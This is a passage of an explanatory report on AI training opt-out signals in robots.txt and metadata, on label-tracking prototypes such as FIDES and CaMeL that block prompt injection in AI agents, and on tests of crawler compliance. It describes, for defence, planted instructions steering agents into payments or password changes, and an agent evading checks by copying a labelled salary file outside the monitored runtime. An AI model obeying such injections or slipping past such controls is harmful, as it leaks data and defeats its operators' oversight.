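The vocabulary defines only what the words mean. The header and the robots.txt line in the example above come from the companion draft by Illyes and Thomson, which has moved more slowly. IETF drafts expire after six months unless their authors post a new version. The October 2025 version was due to expire on 1 May 2026, and a listing from the spring, *AI Preferences (aipref) Internet Drafts*, showed no successor, though the vocabulary had just been updated. By August, Lumar's *AIPREF Content-Usage* described the attachment draft as lapsed. Lumar, which checks websites for compatibility with AI agents, will not score sites on the signal until that draft becomes a standard. The working group has not abandoned the draft, and in November Cooper still counted it as one of the two the group had formally adopted.

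Several rules in the October version could surprise a website owner. Preferences apply only to pages that a crawler may fetch. If the newspaper bars crawlers from its archive, the archive has no usage preference, so a scraper that ignores the bar will find no refusal of training there. A crawler may also keep a copy of robots.txt for up to 24 hours, so a new refusal can take up to a day to reach it.

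The rule about groups is easier to overlook. As with the older crawling rules, a crawler that finds a group under its own name follows that group and skips the general one. In Illyes and Thomson's example, the general group refuses training on most of a site, while a separate group for ExampleBot allows it. An owner can also exempt a crawler by accident. If the newspaper once wrote a group for a search engine's crawler, and now adds `train-ai=n` only to the general group, it has expressed no preference to that search engine.

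Existing software is also an obstacle because Content-Usage is a new kind of line. *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026) notes that Google's robots.txt parser drops lines it does not recognise, so Content-Usage has no effect there until Google changes the parser.

### The shared training token

The signal announced on 30 October avoids the parser problem by reusing lines that crawlers already understand. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, proposed it in a ten-page draft, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* (Kelley, 2026). Where robots.txt would normally name a crawler, the owner writes the name of a use, which Kelley calls a policy token:

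```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

A company that supports the token, which isn't the name of any crawler, looks up this group in addition to its own crawler's group. It reads Disallow as a preference against training and Allow as a preference for it. The longest matching path takes precedence, as usual, so this owner objects to training on a picture at `/photos/flood.jpg` but agrees to training on a logo at `/press-kit/logo.png`. The AIPREF vocabulary defines training.

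The token does not stop anyone from fetching a page. Moon (2026), in *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls*, described it as a signal that blocks scraping for AI training, but Sasson notes that a training crawler that respects the token still requests the page, so the owner is relying on how the page is handled after the download.

A group marked with an asterisk never applies to the policy token, so a newspaper that blocks unknown crawlers with `User-agent: *` and `Disallow: /` has expressed no preference about training through this mechanism. If these groups did apply, every general `Allow: /` would also count as consent to training, including on sites whose owners wrote the file before generative AI existed.

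If a file has no group for the token, the owner has stated no preference. Kelley observes that this is true of every robots.txt file published so far. specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* advises owners to keep their existing rules for individual crawlers, because the new group does not replace them.

### How each company will apply it

No company had announced working support by late November. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) compares the companies' announcements and finds that they had not agreed on a starting date. The companies also differ on whether refusing training affects grounding, which means giving a model web content to use while it answers a question.

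| Company | What a refusal through the token covers | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Training of future Gemini models, and grounding in Gemini Apps and Vertex AI, unless the site has its own Google-Extended rule | Early 2027 |
| Microsoft | Training only, with a separate setting for grounding | 1 February 2027 |
| OpenAI | Training | "In the coming months" |
| Anthropic | Training | Under development, no date |

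Google already had a robots.txt name, Google-Extended, that controls training and grounding together. Google will treat a refusal through the shared token as a refusal of Google-Extended too, unless the site has set Google-Extended itself. According to Sasson, Google's documentation offers no way to refuse training while keeping grounding. A newspaper that wants Gemini to cite its articles but not train on them has to allow both uses or refuse both. Neither choice affects its place in Google Search. A separate control in Google's tools for site owners covers the AI-written answers within Google Search, and PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* reports that it does not affect training.

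Microsoft lets owners decide about grounding separately, page by page, and allows it by default. A middle setting, DisallowExtended, keeps a page available to Microsoft's own products, such as Copilot, but withholds it from the grounding service that Microsoft sells to other businesses.

Microsoft also lets owners set a training preference for a single page, which overrides robots.txt. If robots.txt allows training and the page setting disallows it, Microsoft's rule and the AIPREF rule both give "disallowed". If robots.txt disallows training and the page setting allows it, the AIPREF rule still gives "disallowed", but Microsoft's gives "allowed".

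Microsoft is also retiring two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, which it had accepted as refusals of training and grounding. Reports give several dates for the change because it happens in stages. Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*, lists four:

- On 15 December 2026, sites that use the old tags can start to record a temporary grounding preference.
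- On 1 February 2027, Microsoft begins to honour the new preferences as it crawls.
- On 1 March 2027, the old tags stop working as AI controls.
- On 30 September 2027, the temporary preferences expire.

A publisher that simply leaves its old tags in place will lose its protection in March. One that switches gradually may lose some of it sooner. Sasson reports that Microsoft ignores the old tags on an entire site once it finds either new preference anywhere on that site. If a newspaper converted its sports pages first, the old tags would no longer protect its other pages. An access control on the newspaper's own server could not expire in this way, because Microsoft would not decide what it meant.

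OpenAI has separate names for its training crawler, GPTBot, and its search crawler, OAI-SearchBot. OpenAI says in its documentation that it may use a single crawl for both purposes if a site allows both crawlers. A site owner therefore can't always tell from the crawler's name how OpenAI will use a page. Sasson found no statement from OpenAI about what happens when the shared token and a GPTBot rule conflict.

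### Objections to the token

All the reasons Rijo quotes from the companies concern convenience. Google wrote that site owners would no longer have to manage separate instructions for every AI developer, and OpenAI and Microsoft made much the same point. This is a real benefit, because a rule for a use, unlike a rule for a named crawler, can apply to companies the site owner has never heard of, provided they choose to look for it.

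Phillips (2026), in *One Signal, Three Decisions*, objects that owners still do most of the work, because they have to manage training, grounding and search separately and cannot verify whether anyone complies. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, likewise stresses that publishers have to trust the companies to comply. The default adds to this burden. Kelley's draft does not treat silence as consent, but a developer that wants the data has a strong incentive to do so. An owner who has never heard of the token is then treated the same as one who welcomes training. A default of refusal would shift the burden to developers, but it would also withhold pages whose owners don't mind. The convenience argument doesn't settle which default is better, because it applies only to owners who have already decided to refuse.

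The promises also cover only what the four companies do with the signal when they read it. A developer can obtain the same pages from a business that scrapes the web and sells the results. *One robots.txt line, four AI companies* (Kessler, 2026) discusses what buyers of such data should ask their suppliers. If the supplier did not keep the site's robots.txt from the day of the scrape, the buyer receives text with no preference attached. Under the AIPREF rules, the text's status is then unknown, even if the owner had refused. A developer that wanted to honour refusals could insist on suppliers who record them, but Kelley's mechanism does not oblige it to.

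Cooper's main complaint is that the token covers only training, although the industry's attention has shifted to grounding, the material models read while answering. She also finds it notable that the token has no counterpart for search. Google and Microsoft, which together run almost the entire web search market, could have given sites a simple way to allow search but refuse training, and the AIPREF group's definition of search was nearly settled. The omission of grounding is easier to defend because the group still has no agreed definition that a token could use. But a newspaper may lose more readers to a chatbot that summarises this morning's article than to a model trained on last year's, and the shared token does not let it object to the summary.

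The token might become the usual way to refuse training even if the IETF never approves it. Kelley's draft is an individual submission, which anyone can make, and the IETF receives more than 1,000 of them a year. Cooper argues that support from the four largest search and AI providers could make that status irrelevant. Competition law has also become part of the discussion. On 25 November, Mark Nottingham wrote to the working group's mailing list under the heading *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns* (Nottingham, 2026). Three days later, Phillips still described Kelley's draft as having no formal status.

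### Signals tied to a place

The policy token and the AIPREF line in robots.txt apply to a web address, as do several competing signals. Cloudflare (2025), which delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, introduced its Content Signals Policy in September 2025. The policy adds a line to robots.txt where owners can say yes or no to search, AI training and AI input. Cloudflare presented it as a way to avoid choosing between leaving content open to unwanted uses and putting it behind a login. An IETF draft of the idea, *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025), was due to expire in April 2026.

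Cloudflare also has a service, Markdown for Agents, that converts web pages into simplified text for AI agents. Nuxt SEO, a guide for web developers, reports that the service passes on the site's own content-signal header if there is one, and otherwise sends a header that allows training, search and AI input. An AI developer that reads this default header sees explicit permission, even though the site's owner may not have stated a preference. A newspaper that had refused training in robots.txt but never set a header could therefore refuse training in one place and allow it in the other. Keller and Thomson caution that a recipient often cannot tell whose preference it is reading, which matters here because the header may reflect Cloudflare's default rather than the owner's choice.

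The Text and Data Mining Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) is a simpler signal that lets an owner reserve the right to mine a site's content. The owner puts the reservation in a file at a fixed address on the server or in a tag on each page, and can link to a fuller policy.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL), launched in 2025, lets an owner set terms for use as well as refuse it. A line in robots.txt points to a licence file, which can ask for payment or attribution. This suits a newspaper that is willing to sell its archive to AI developers, because `train-ai=n` cannot include a price. A developer that ignores robots.txt can ignore the licence file just as easily. RSL is stronger when the server withholds the content until the crawler presents a licence, but then the server provides the protection and the file only explains how to get access.

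All these signals are designed for people who run websites and work poorly for the photographer, who cannot edit the newspaper's robots.txt. In a position paper for a workshop on AI and the web, OpenAI called robots.txt an incomplete solution, partly for this reason and partly because people constantly quote and repost creators' work. A site that publishes many people's work could in principle write a separate rule for every picture, but a robots.txt file can hold only 500 kibibytes, enough for about 10,000 pictures at 50 characters a rule.

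### Signals tied to a file

A creator can put the condition in the picture file itself, using either the IPTC's metadata field or provenance metadata, a record of where the file came from and how people have changed it. The best-known provenance format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry standards group. A camera or an editing program adds the record to the file and signs it cryptographically. The record can include a statement about training and data mining, which a related body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), now maintains. In it, the creator can separately allow, refuse or set conditions on generative training, other AI training, data mining and use as model input.

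The signature lets a recipient detect changes. If a photo agency altered the photographer's "not allowed" to "allowed", the signature would no longer match. The hash protected the patient's sticky policy in the same way, but here the picture isn't encrypted, so anyone can delete the entire record and the picture will still open normally. To an honest dataset builder, it then looks just like a picture whose creator never stated a condition.

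What happens to a condition when someone reuses the flood picture depends on where the condition was:

| Location of the condition | Someone saves the picture | Someone takes a screenshot | Someone uploads the saved file to another site |
|---|---|---|---|
| File on the server (policy token, content signals, RSL, TDMRep) | Lost | Lost | The new site's rules apply |
| HTTP header | Lost, unless the software records it | Lost | The new server's header applies, if it sends one |
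| Tag in the web page | Lost, unless the page is saved too | Lost | Lost |
| Metadata in the picture (IPTC, C2PA/CAWG) | Kept | Lost | Kept only if the new site preserves metadata |

A screenshot defeats all of them because it saves what is on the screen as a new file. A reader who takes one just to show a friend the flooded street still produces a copy without them, and a crawler may find that copy on a forum a week later.

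To survive screenshots and copying between sites, a condition has to be recoverable from the image itself. Illyes and Thomson mention registries, databases that store preferences together with a way of identifying the content, and suggest that these could keep a preference connected to a work as it moves between sites. The creator could hide a watermark in the pixels, or the registry could compute a fingerprint from the picture's appearance. Either can still work after a screenshot if the picture has not changed too much. But checking every picture against a registry is more work for the dataset builder than reading a metadata field, and a builder who doesn't want to find refusals can skip the check.

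Reposting can also replace a refusal with a permission. Suppose the forum's robots.txt contains the policy token with `Allow: /` because its owner is happy to have its discussions used for training. The crawler now has one copy of the flood picture from the newspaper, marked "disallowed", and one from the forum, marked "allowed". If the dataset builder recognises them as the same picture and combines the two statements, the AIPREF rule correctly gives the refusal priority. But builders usually look for duplicates to discard the extra copies. If they keep only the forum's copy and its preference, the photographer appears to have agreed to training.

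## Prototypes that track labels around an AI agent

A do-not-train signal works only if whoever reads it complies. A company that runs an AI agent can enforce conditions on the data in its own systems, because it controls the computers on which the agent works. It can put ordinary code between the model and its tools that keeps a label on every piece of data and lets a tool run only if the labels permit it. Researchers at Microsoft, Google DeepMind and several universities have built prototypes of this kind since 2025.

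These prototypes were built mainly to stop prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file, hoping an agent will read and obey them. But the same code can enforce a condition such as "HR only", because a rule about who may receive data works the same way with or without an attacker.

### How FIDES works

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's prototype, FIDES. The paper starts from the loop that most agents run. A program sends the model the conversation so far, including the user's request and the results of earlier tool calls. The model replies with either an answer or a request to call a tool, such as one that reads a mailbox. The program makes the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. Because the model's request is only text naming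 a tool and its arguments, the program can always block the call.

FIDES gives every message and tool result a label with two parts. One part lists who may read the data, and the other marks the data as "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an outsider could have tampered with it. The user's request starts out as trusted and readable by everyone. A stranger's email is untrusted, and only its sender and recipients may read it. A tool can label each field of its result separately, so an email's date can be trusted even if its text is not.

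When the agent combines data, the result keeps every source's restrictions, as under the union rule. If Ann, Bob and Cem may read one document, and Bob, Cem and Dee may read another, only Bob and Cem may read a text based on both. A result is also untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted.

FIDES cannot determine which parts of the conversation influenced the model's reply, so it gives the reply the combined label of everything in the model's context. Any tool call the model requests gets the same label. The call's result gets that label combined with the labels of any data the tool read.

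Before each call, FIDES compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules:

- **Trusted action:** a call with real consequences, such as a payment, may run only if no untrusted data influenced the request.
- **Permitted flow:** a call that sends data may run only if all its recipients are on the data's reader list. For recipients R and permitted readers S, this means R ⊆ S.

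If the call breaks the policy, it doesn't run. In the experiments, FIDES then reported the refusal to the model so that it could try another way.

Under these rules alone, an agent that read one email from a stranger could no longer take actions such as making payments, because the whole conversation would become untrusted. FIDES therefore hides data from the model. When a tool returns something with a stricter label than the conversation has, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only a name, such as `#read_emails_0`. The model can use this name in later calls, and FIDES fills in the content when the call runs. If a user wants three emails forwarded to a colleague, the model can arrange it without reading them, so nothing in the emails can change its choice of tool or recipient.

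FIDES summarises the emails with a second, quarantined model that has no tools, and stores the summary in another variable under the emails' label. Instructions hidden in an email could still ruin the summary, but they could not make the agent pay anyone.

Other tasks depend on what the data contains, such as "if someone has asked for a meeting, put it in my calendar". For these, the planning model can ask the quarantined model a yes-or-no question and read only the answer. The answer comes from untrusted text, but a single bit is unlikely to carry an attack, so a policy may accept it. The planning model can also read the whole variable, but then the conversation takes on the variable's label and FIDES blocks more later calls.

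### CaMeL: origin and readers on every value

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A planning model receives the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter then runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs information from emails or documents, a quarantined model extracts it and returns it to the interpreter, not to the planning model.

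The interpreter records where each value came from ("Sources") and who may see it ("Readers"). For example, if the quarantined model finds Bob's email address in a chat, the interpreter lists the chat as a source of the address. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a small policy function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their records, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. A policy for payments could require the account number to come from the user's own request.

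Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, note that such functions can express rules that a simple comparison of labels cannot. But CaMeL's protection depends on someone writing every function correctly.

CaMeL checks one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before any tool runs, which allows rules that Schneider's halting monitors cannot enforce, such as "Every ticket that the agent opens must eventually be closed". The plan is a program, and the checker can reject it if some path through it never closes the ticket. The same method could reject a plan that copies a file and has no step to delete the copy, although it can't guarantee that the deletion will succeed.

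### A salary file marked "HR only"

Suppose an employee in human resources (HR) asks an agent to summarise the company's salary file and email the summary to Pat, an outside consultant. The company's document store labels the file as readable only by Ana, Ben and Chloe, who make up the HR department. In FIDES, the labels develop as follows:

| Step | What happens | Trusted? | Who may read the data |
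|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The employee makes the request | Yes | Everyone |
| 2 | The model requests the salary file | Yes | Everyone |
| 3 | FIDES stores the contents as `#file_0` | Yes | Ana, Ben, Chloe |
| 4 | The quarantined model writes a summary, which FIDES stores as `#summary_0` | Yes | Ana, Ben, Chloe |
| 5 | The model requests an email to Pat containing `#summary_0` | Yes | Ana, Ben, Chloe |

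At step 5, FIDES checks whether the set of recipients, {Pat}, is a subset of the permitted readers, {Ana, Ben, Chloe}. It isn't, so FIDES blocks the email. CaMeL would also block it if it had a policy function that compared the recipients with the summary's Readers record.

The test uses only the recipient and the label. FIDES refuses the email whether the model is carrying out an honest request, obeying a planted instruction, mistaking Pat for a colleague or pursuing some aim of its own. Rewording the summary doesn't get the email through. Neither does opening the file and typing the figures into the email, because once the model opens the file, the whole conversation and everything the model writes from then on become readable only by Ana, Ben and Chloe. The rule also ignores whether the content is harmless, so it would block an email that said only how many people the company employs.

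This outcome depends on the reader rule being mandatory, as the example assumes. In the experiments in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a tool that sends data has to satisfy only one of the two rules. The HR employee's request is trusted, so the email to Pat would go out, on the assumption that a user who asks for a disclosure intends it. This is sensible protection against outsiders, but the company has to make the reader rule mandatory if "HR only" is also to bind the person giving the instructions.

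The trusted-action rule offers less protection against the model itself. Kolluri and colleagues assume, as FIDES and CaMeL do, that the planning model is trustworthy and only the data might be hostile. A payment the model came up with by itself before reading anything untrusted would therefore count as a trusted action. The reader rule stops the agent from passing on labelled data even if the model is untrustworthy. But it may not prevent indirect leaks, because someone who can watch which tools the agent calls may be able to infer something about the salaries. Costa and colleagues left such inferences out of their guarantee because preventing them would essentially mean forbidding publicly visible actions once the agent had read anything secret.

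*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers, argues that a system should block prohibited actions whether they result from manipulation, error or misaligned objectives. By that standard, a mandatory reader list is the most useful part of these designs.

### What the checks cost

Researchers have tested most of these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and Slack tasks in simulated applications. They plant instructions in the data the agent reads, then count how often the agent carries them out. They also count how many ordinary tasks it completes when there is no attack.

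Costa and colleagues ran the benchmark with GPT-4o as the model. The completion rates below give the four applications equal weight:

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 152 | 84% |
| FIDES, no label checks | 21 | 61% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 50% |

The checks stopped every attack that would have broken the policies. They also halved the ordinary agent's completion rate, and hiding data in variables recovered only a small part of the loss. FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent with checks when both used GPT-4o, and 16 points more when both used o1, a model better at reasoning. Some of the remaining failures occurred because the system worked as intended. Many banking tasks, for instance, tell the agent to read a file and follow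 the instructions in it, which a defence against planted instructions has to prevent.

AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The experiment therefore shows how well FIDES enforces correct labels, but not how well it would work with a real company's labels.

CaMeL also completes fewer tasks when its policies are on. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, reran it three times on each of the 16 banking tasks. With the policies on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs with each of the two models they tried, about half as many as with the policies off. In the completed runs, the policies blocked every attack, including a few that had succeeded without them.

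SPA, the system by Girrens and Wang, also writes a complete plan in advance, but checks all its labels before any tool runs. It covers some indirect leaks as well, because a step that runs only if a secret condition is true inherits the secret's label. Using GPT-5.4-nano, SPA completed 53.0% of the AgentDojo tasks without label checks and 29.0% with them. The checks rejected about 53% of all plans, mostly because a plan used the untrusted output of one tool in a call that required trusted data. SPA doesn't let the model revise a rejected plan, because an attacker could use the refusals to find a plan that passes. An agent that could revise its plans might complete more tasks.

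In return, the labels added very little security on this benchmark. Attacks succeeded in only 0.4% of SPA's 949 runs without label checks, and the checks reduced this to zero. Most of the protection must have come from the model or from writing the plan before any untrusted data arrived. Similarly, Garby and colleagues found that only 47 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack really test the label checks. In the other 97, the attack needs a tool or file that the plan would never use, so a fixed plan generally defeats it without labels.

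### Fewer approvals, stronger proofs

Kolluri and colleagues object to how these studies measure the drawbacks of labels. They argue that real agents usually ask a person to approve consequential actions, so the fair comparison is with an agent that keeps interrupting its user. For each design, they counted the approvals needed on the AgentDojo tasks it completed, and how many tasks it completed without any. An ordinary agent had to ask before every consequential action, while agents with labels asked only when a call broke the policy.

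With o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed an average of 48.2 approvals across the benchmark, compared with 32.4 for an ordinary agent with labels and 18.8 for FIDES. The share of tasks completed without approval rose from 24.3% for the ordinary agent to 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for PRUDENTIA, Kolluri and colleagues' own system. PRUDENTIA builds on FIDES but tells the model about the labels and policies so that it can take them into account when planning. The enforcement code stays the same, and a model that ignores this information is refused more often and gains no extra access.

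PRUDENTIA did even better on WASP, a benchmark of simulated GitLab and Reddit pages. Planted instructions diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and model. They never diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals and took about as many steps as the ordinary agent. The tasks suited PRUDENTIA because an agent can upvote a post or add a comment without reading untrusted text.

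These figures assume that people approve every harmless action and stop every harmful one. People who receive many approval requests tend to grant them without checking, so a design that sends fewer requests may also lead to better decisions. Kolluri and colleagues did not test this with real users.

Garby and colleagues worked on a different weakness, mistakes in the label-tracking code itself. They describe two ways secrets can escape CaMeL's tracking, one of them through ordinary code wrapped around the part that CaMeL tracks. Their alternative is the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents in which every operation passes labels on. They proved in Lean, a proof-checking language, that secret data cannot influence public results in any LLMbda program, including programs that the model writes during a run. The proof covers the same interpreter that calls the model, but it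 leaves out what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes.

Randori, an agent built in this language, completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. Both exploited "endorse", a command that lets a plan declare untrusted data trustworthy and that three of the 16 tasks need. The user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. Without the command, Randori blocked the attack but could not complete legitimate tasks that depend on a file's contents.

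### Do current models still need the labels?

The 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent were against GPT-4o, a 2024 model. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two newer models on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with 20 combinations of task and attack per condition, and no attack succeeded against either model without a defence. A separate gateway that allowed only listed actions therefore had no successful attacks to prevent, and it lowered task completion from 100% to 80% by blocking a legitimate first payment to a new payee. However, the models did request seven actions that the attacker wanted when under attack, including two password changes, and the gateway blocked them all.

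*AutoDojo* (2026) found that the benchmark's fixed attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence. A defence called PIGuard cut that to zero, but attacks that AutoDojo generated still got past it 8.2% of the time overall and 13.2% on banking tasks, more often than the fixed attack had succeeded with no defence. However, *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports large differences in behaviour among 13 models on AgentDojo, and in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) a different kind of injection succeeded in 47.3% of undefended runs with two recent models.

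So the standard attack in AgentDojo no longer measures much of the security that labels add. For a model that already resists the attack, the benchmark mainly measures how much the checks reduce the model's usefulness, and it may understate that loss. *AgentDyn* (2026), a harder benchmark with less predictable tasks, found that defences which left GPT-4o fairly useful on AgentDojo made it complete far fewer tasks.

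These results do not show that labels are unnecessary, because a low success rate for known attacks is weak evidence about new ones. More importantly, AgentDojo tests whether outsiders can hijack an agent, but the salary example needs no outsider, only a user who asks for something the label forbids. None of these evaluations measures how often models refuse such requests on their own, so the results cannot be used to estimate how many forbidden disclosures a reader list would prevent. The case for the reader list rests on how the code works and, for the LLMbda calculus, on a proof.

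### Who supplies the labels

FIDES would send the salary summary to Pat if the document store had labelled the file as public. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore says that a system's guarantees hold only if both the labels and the code that enforces them are correct.

Many sources supply no labels. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, although somebody may have shared it more widely. They also suggest a system could mark a document as trusted after a detector finds no planted instructions in it. That would save work, but the label would be only as reliable as the detector.

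Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* that tools supply the labels. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that includes only a few optional hints about what a tool does. The proposal would require each tool to declare what it can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. Code outside the agent would stop private data from reaching any tool that writes to external services, and would ask the user when a tag is "unsure".

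Doshi and colleagues give the example of a calendar agent that moves a work meeting because of a medical appointment, then emails the user's colleagues and mentions the appointment. There is no attacker, and each tool does its job correctly. A tag that makes the details of an event private to its attendees would stop the email. They checked a formal model of the scheme, in which the leak occurred only without the rules. They have not yet built the enforcement software.

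The papers on these prototypes acknowledge that someone has to vouch for the labels. A company can trust the tools it wrote, but tools from an open market would need certification or an approved vendor. *APPA* (2026) treats tools without complete labels cautiously, so that any call that passes with partial information would also pass with the full label.

The tags could carry other usage conditions, such as the photographer's refusal of AI training. But the published evaluations test only reader lists and trust, so nobody has measured how well such a condition would work.

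Even a correct "trusted" label does not show that the data is true. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) criticises FIDES and CaMeL for judging data only by where it came from. If the figure an agent needs is on an untrusted website, the agent cannot act on it even if the figure is correct. The paper proposes accepting such a figure when enough independent sources confirm it.

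### Outside the monitored runtime

Like the check in the marketing firm's training tool, these checks fail if the agent can get around them. An HR agent that could run any command might copy the salary file to a place where FIDES doesn't track it and then email the unlabelled copy. Giving the agent only tools that report to the runtime closes this gap but makes the agent less useful. SPA can run each tool in a sealed container with no network access.

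Labels are harder to track with agents than with older software because agents use so many outside services. *PACE* (2026) observes that data loses its labels when it passes through a service that the runtime cannot look inside. PACE tries to recover the connection by comparing the arguments of each new call with values it has already recorded. Its provenance map relies on those values, so text that a service has thoroughly rewritten would be harder to recognise.

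The runtime also does not control data after delivery, so Ana could still send Pat the salary summary herself. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes another system that labels an agent's data, and states that the system cannot stop a trusted recipient from forwarding what it receives.

### When everything carries a label

Restrictions pile up on long-running agents, as they do on large datasets, until little is permitted. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured how far a company could reduce this problem by dividing work among several agents. They simulated the flow of labels without a language model. Most experiments used 1,000 artificial tasks of 20 tool calls each. Certain calls introduced a sensitive label, which spread to every agent that received the data. The researchers used the share of calls that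 introduced the label or ran under it as a rough measure of lost usefulness, although a real policy would block only some of those calls.

Labels spread less when agents could send data directly to whoever needed it. With five working agents and four sensitive calls per task, routing everything through a central coordinator raised the share of affected calls by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links. Using more agents and giving the sensitive tools to a few specialised agents also helped. But every link needs monitoring, and a fully connected group has 10 links with five agents and 190 with twenty. Labels still spread in every arrangement, even one with exactly the links each task required.

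Another approach is to drop the labels of inputs that the agent read but didn't use. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs flowed into a tool call and keeps only their labels. In an AgentDojo test, none of 34 attack calls got through a policy that relied on these estimates. That is a small sample, and the method kept almost all, but not all, of the labels on the attacker's inputs. In the salary example, a missed label would let the summary out, so the guarantee would again depend on a statistical judgement.

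### Who may lift a restriction

Someone will eventually have a good reason to send Pat the salary summary, which means adding Pat to the list of people who may read it. Widening that list is called declassification. Declaring untrusted data trustworthy is called endorsement, and PRUDENTIA lets the user do this. If an email contains a list of ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

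Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out a similar command for declassification, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation. Their system instead prompts for a decision on each call. Zhang's system is even stricter. A person can release particular data to a particular recipient, but only once, and the data keeps its label. If Ana approved one email to Pat, the agent could not use that approval to send Pat next month's figures.

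Randori leaves endorsement to the plan, which the model writes. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that a model could endorse too freely. To limit the damage, they have the model write the plan before it reads any untrusted data. They also prove that endorsement cannot weaken the rules on secrecy, so the reader list on the salary file would still apply even if the model endorsed everything.

The head of HR can release the salary summary because the data belongs to the company. But if the marketing firm's runtime blocked a training run on the flood picture, the request for approval would go to someone at the firm rather than to the photographer.

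## Controlled tests of crawlers and page fetchers

A website owner cannot inspect a crawler's software, but the server's log records what the crawler requested and when. Researchers can set a rule on a site they control and use the log to see which visitors follow it. These tests show whether each operator programmed its crawler to follow the rule, whereas in tests of AI agents, a model may read the rule and decide whether to follow it.

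### Stricter and stricter files on a university site

Every program that requests a web page gives its own name in the request's user-agent header. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) used these names to identify 130 bots (automated visitors) on 36 websites run by their university. The log covered about 3.9 million requests over 40 days in early 2025.

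The main experiment took place on just one of the 36 sites, which the researchers chose because many bots visited it. Support staff changed its robots.txt every two weeks:

1. The original file barred bots from three minor paths and served as the baseline.
2. The second file also asked bots to wait 30 seconds between requests. This "crawl delay" is not part of the official standard, but many sites use it.
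3. The third file allowed most bots into a single directory and barred them from the rest of the site.
4. The fourth file barred most bots from the whole site.

At the university's request, the last two files exempted eight bots, most of them search engine crawlers.

Kim and colleagues scored each bot by how much of its behaviour followed the rule. For the delay, they used the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. For the third file, they used the share of requests that went to the permitted directory or to robots.txt, which a bot may always read. The fourth file barred bots from everything except robots.txt, so a compliant bot would request only that file.

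| Type of bot | 30-second delay | One directory only | Whole site barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants (page fetchers) | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI data scrapers (mainly training crawlers) | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| Search engine crawlers | 78% | 37% | 19% |
| Crawlers for search marketing firms | 65% | 83% | 64% |
| Headless browsers (browsers that run without a window) | 4% | 28% | 1% |
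| All bots, including types not listed | 62% | 31% | 26% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to comply with stricter rules. The scores do fall, but the first column overstates compliance, because many bots already left 30 seconds between requests before the file required it, and a bot that made only one request counted as fully compliant.

Significance tests compared each of the most common bots with its own behaviour under the original file. Six bots slowed down measurably when the file specified a delay, and twelve moved towards compliance under each of the two stricter files. The stricter files therefore changed more bots' behaviour, even though they also led to more violations.

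The low score for search engine crawlers is also hard to interpret, because it may include crawlers that the files exempted. Four of the five search crawlers with individual scores reached at least 93% when the file barred access to the whole site.

### Which bots kept their promises

Amazonbot and Anthropic's training crawler, ClaudeBot, followed both strict files perfectly. OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, scored 100% on the full ban but only 31% when one directory was open, a difference that Kim and colleagues do not explain. ByteDance had not promised to respect robots.txt, and its crawler, Bytespider, scored 0% and 3%.

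Operators' promises did not reliably predict how other bots behaved. Applebot's operator had promised to respect the file, but the bot scored 4% on the full ban. BrightEdge, a marketing crawler whose operator had made a similar promise, scored 0%. PerplexityBot's operator had made no promise, yet the bot scored 90% on the one-directory rule and 20% on the full ban.

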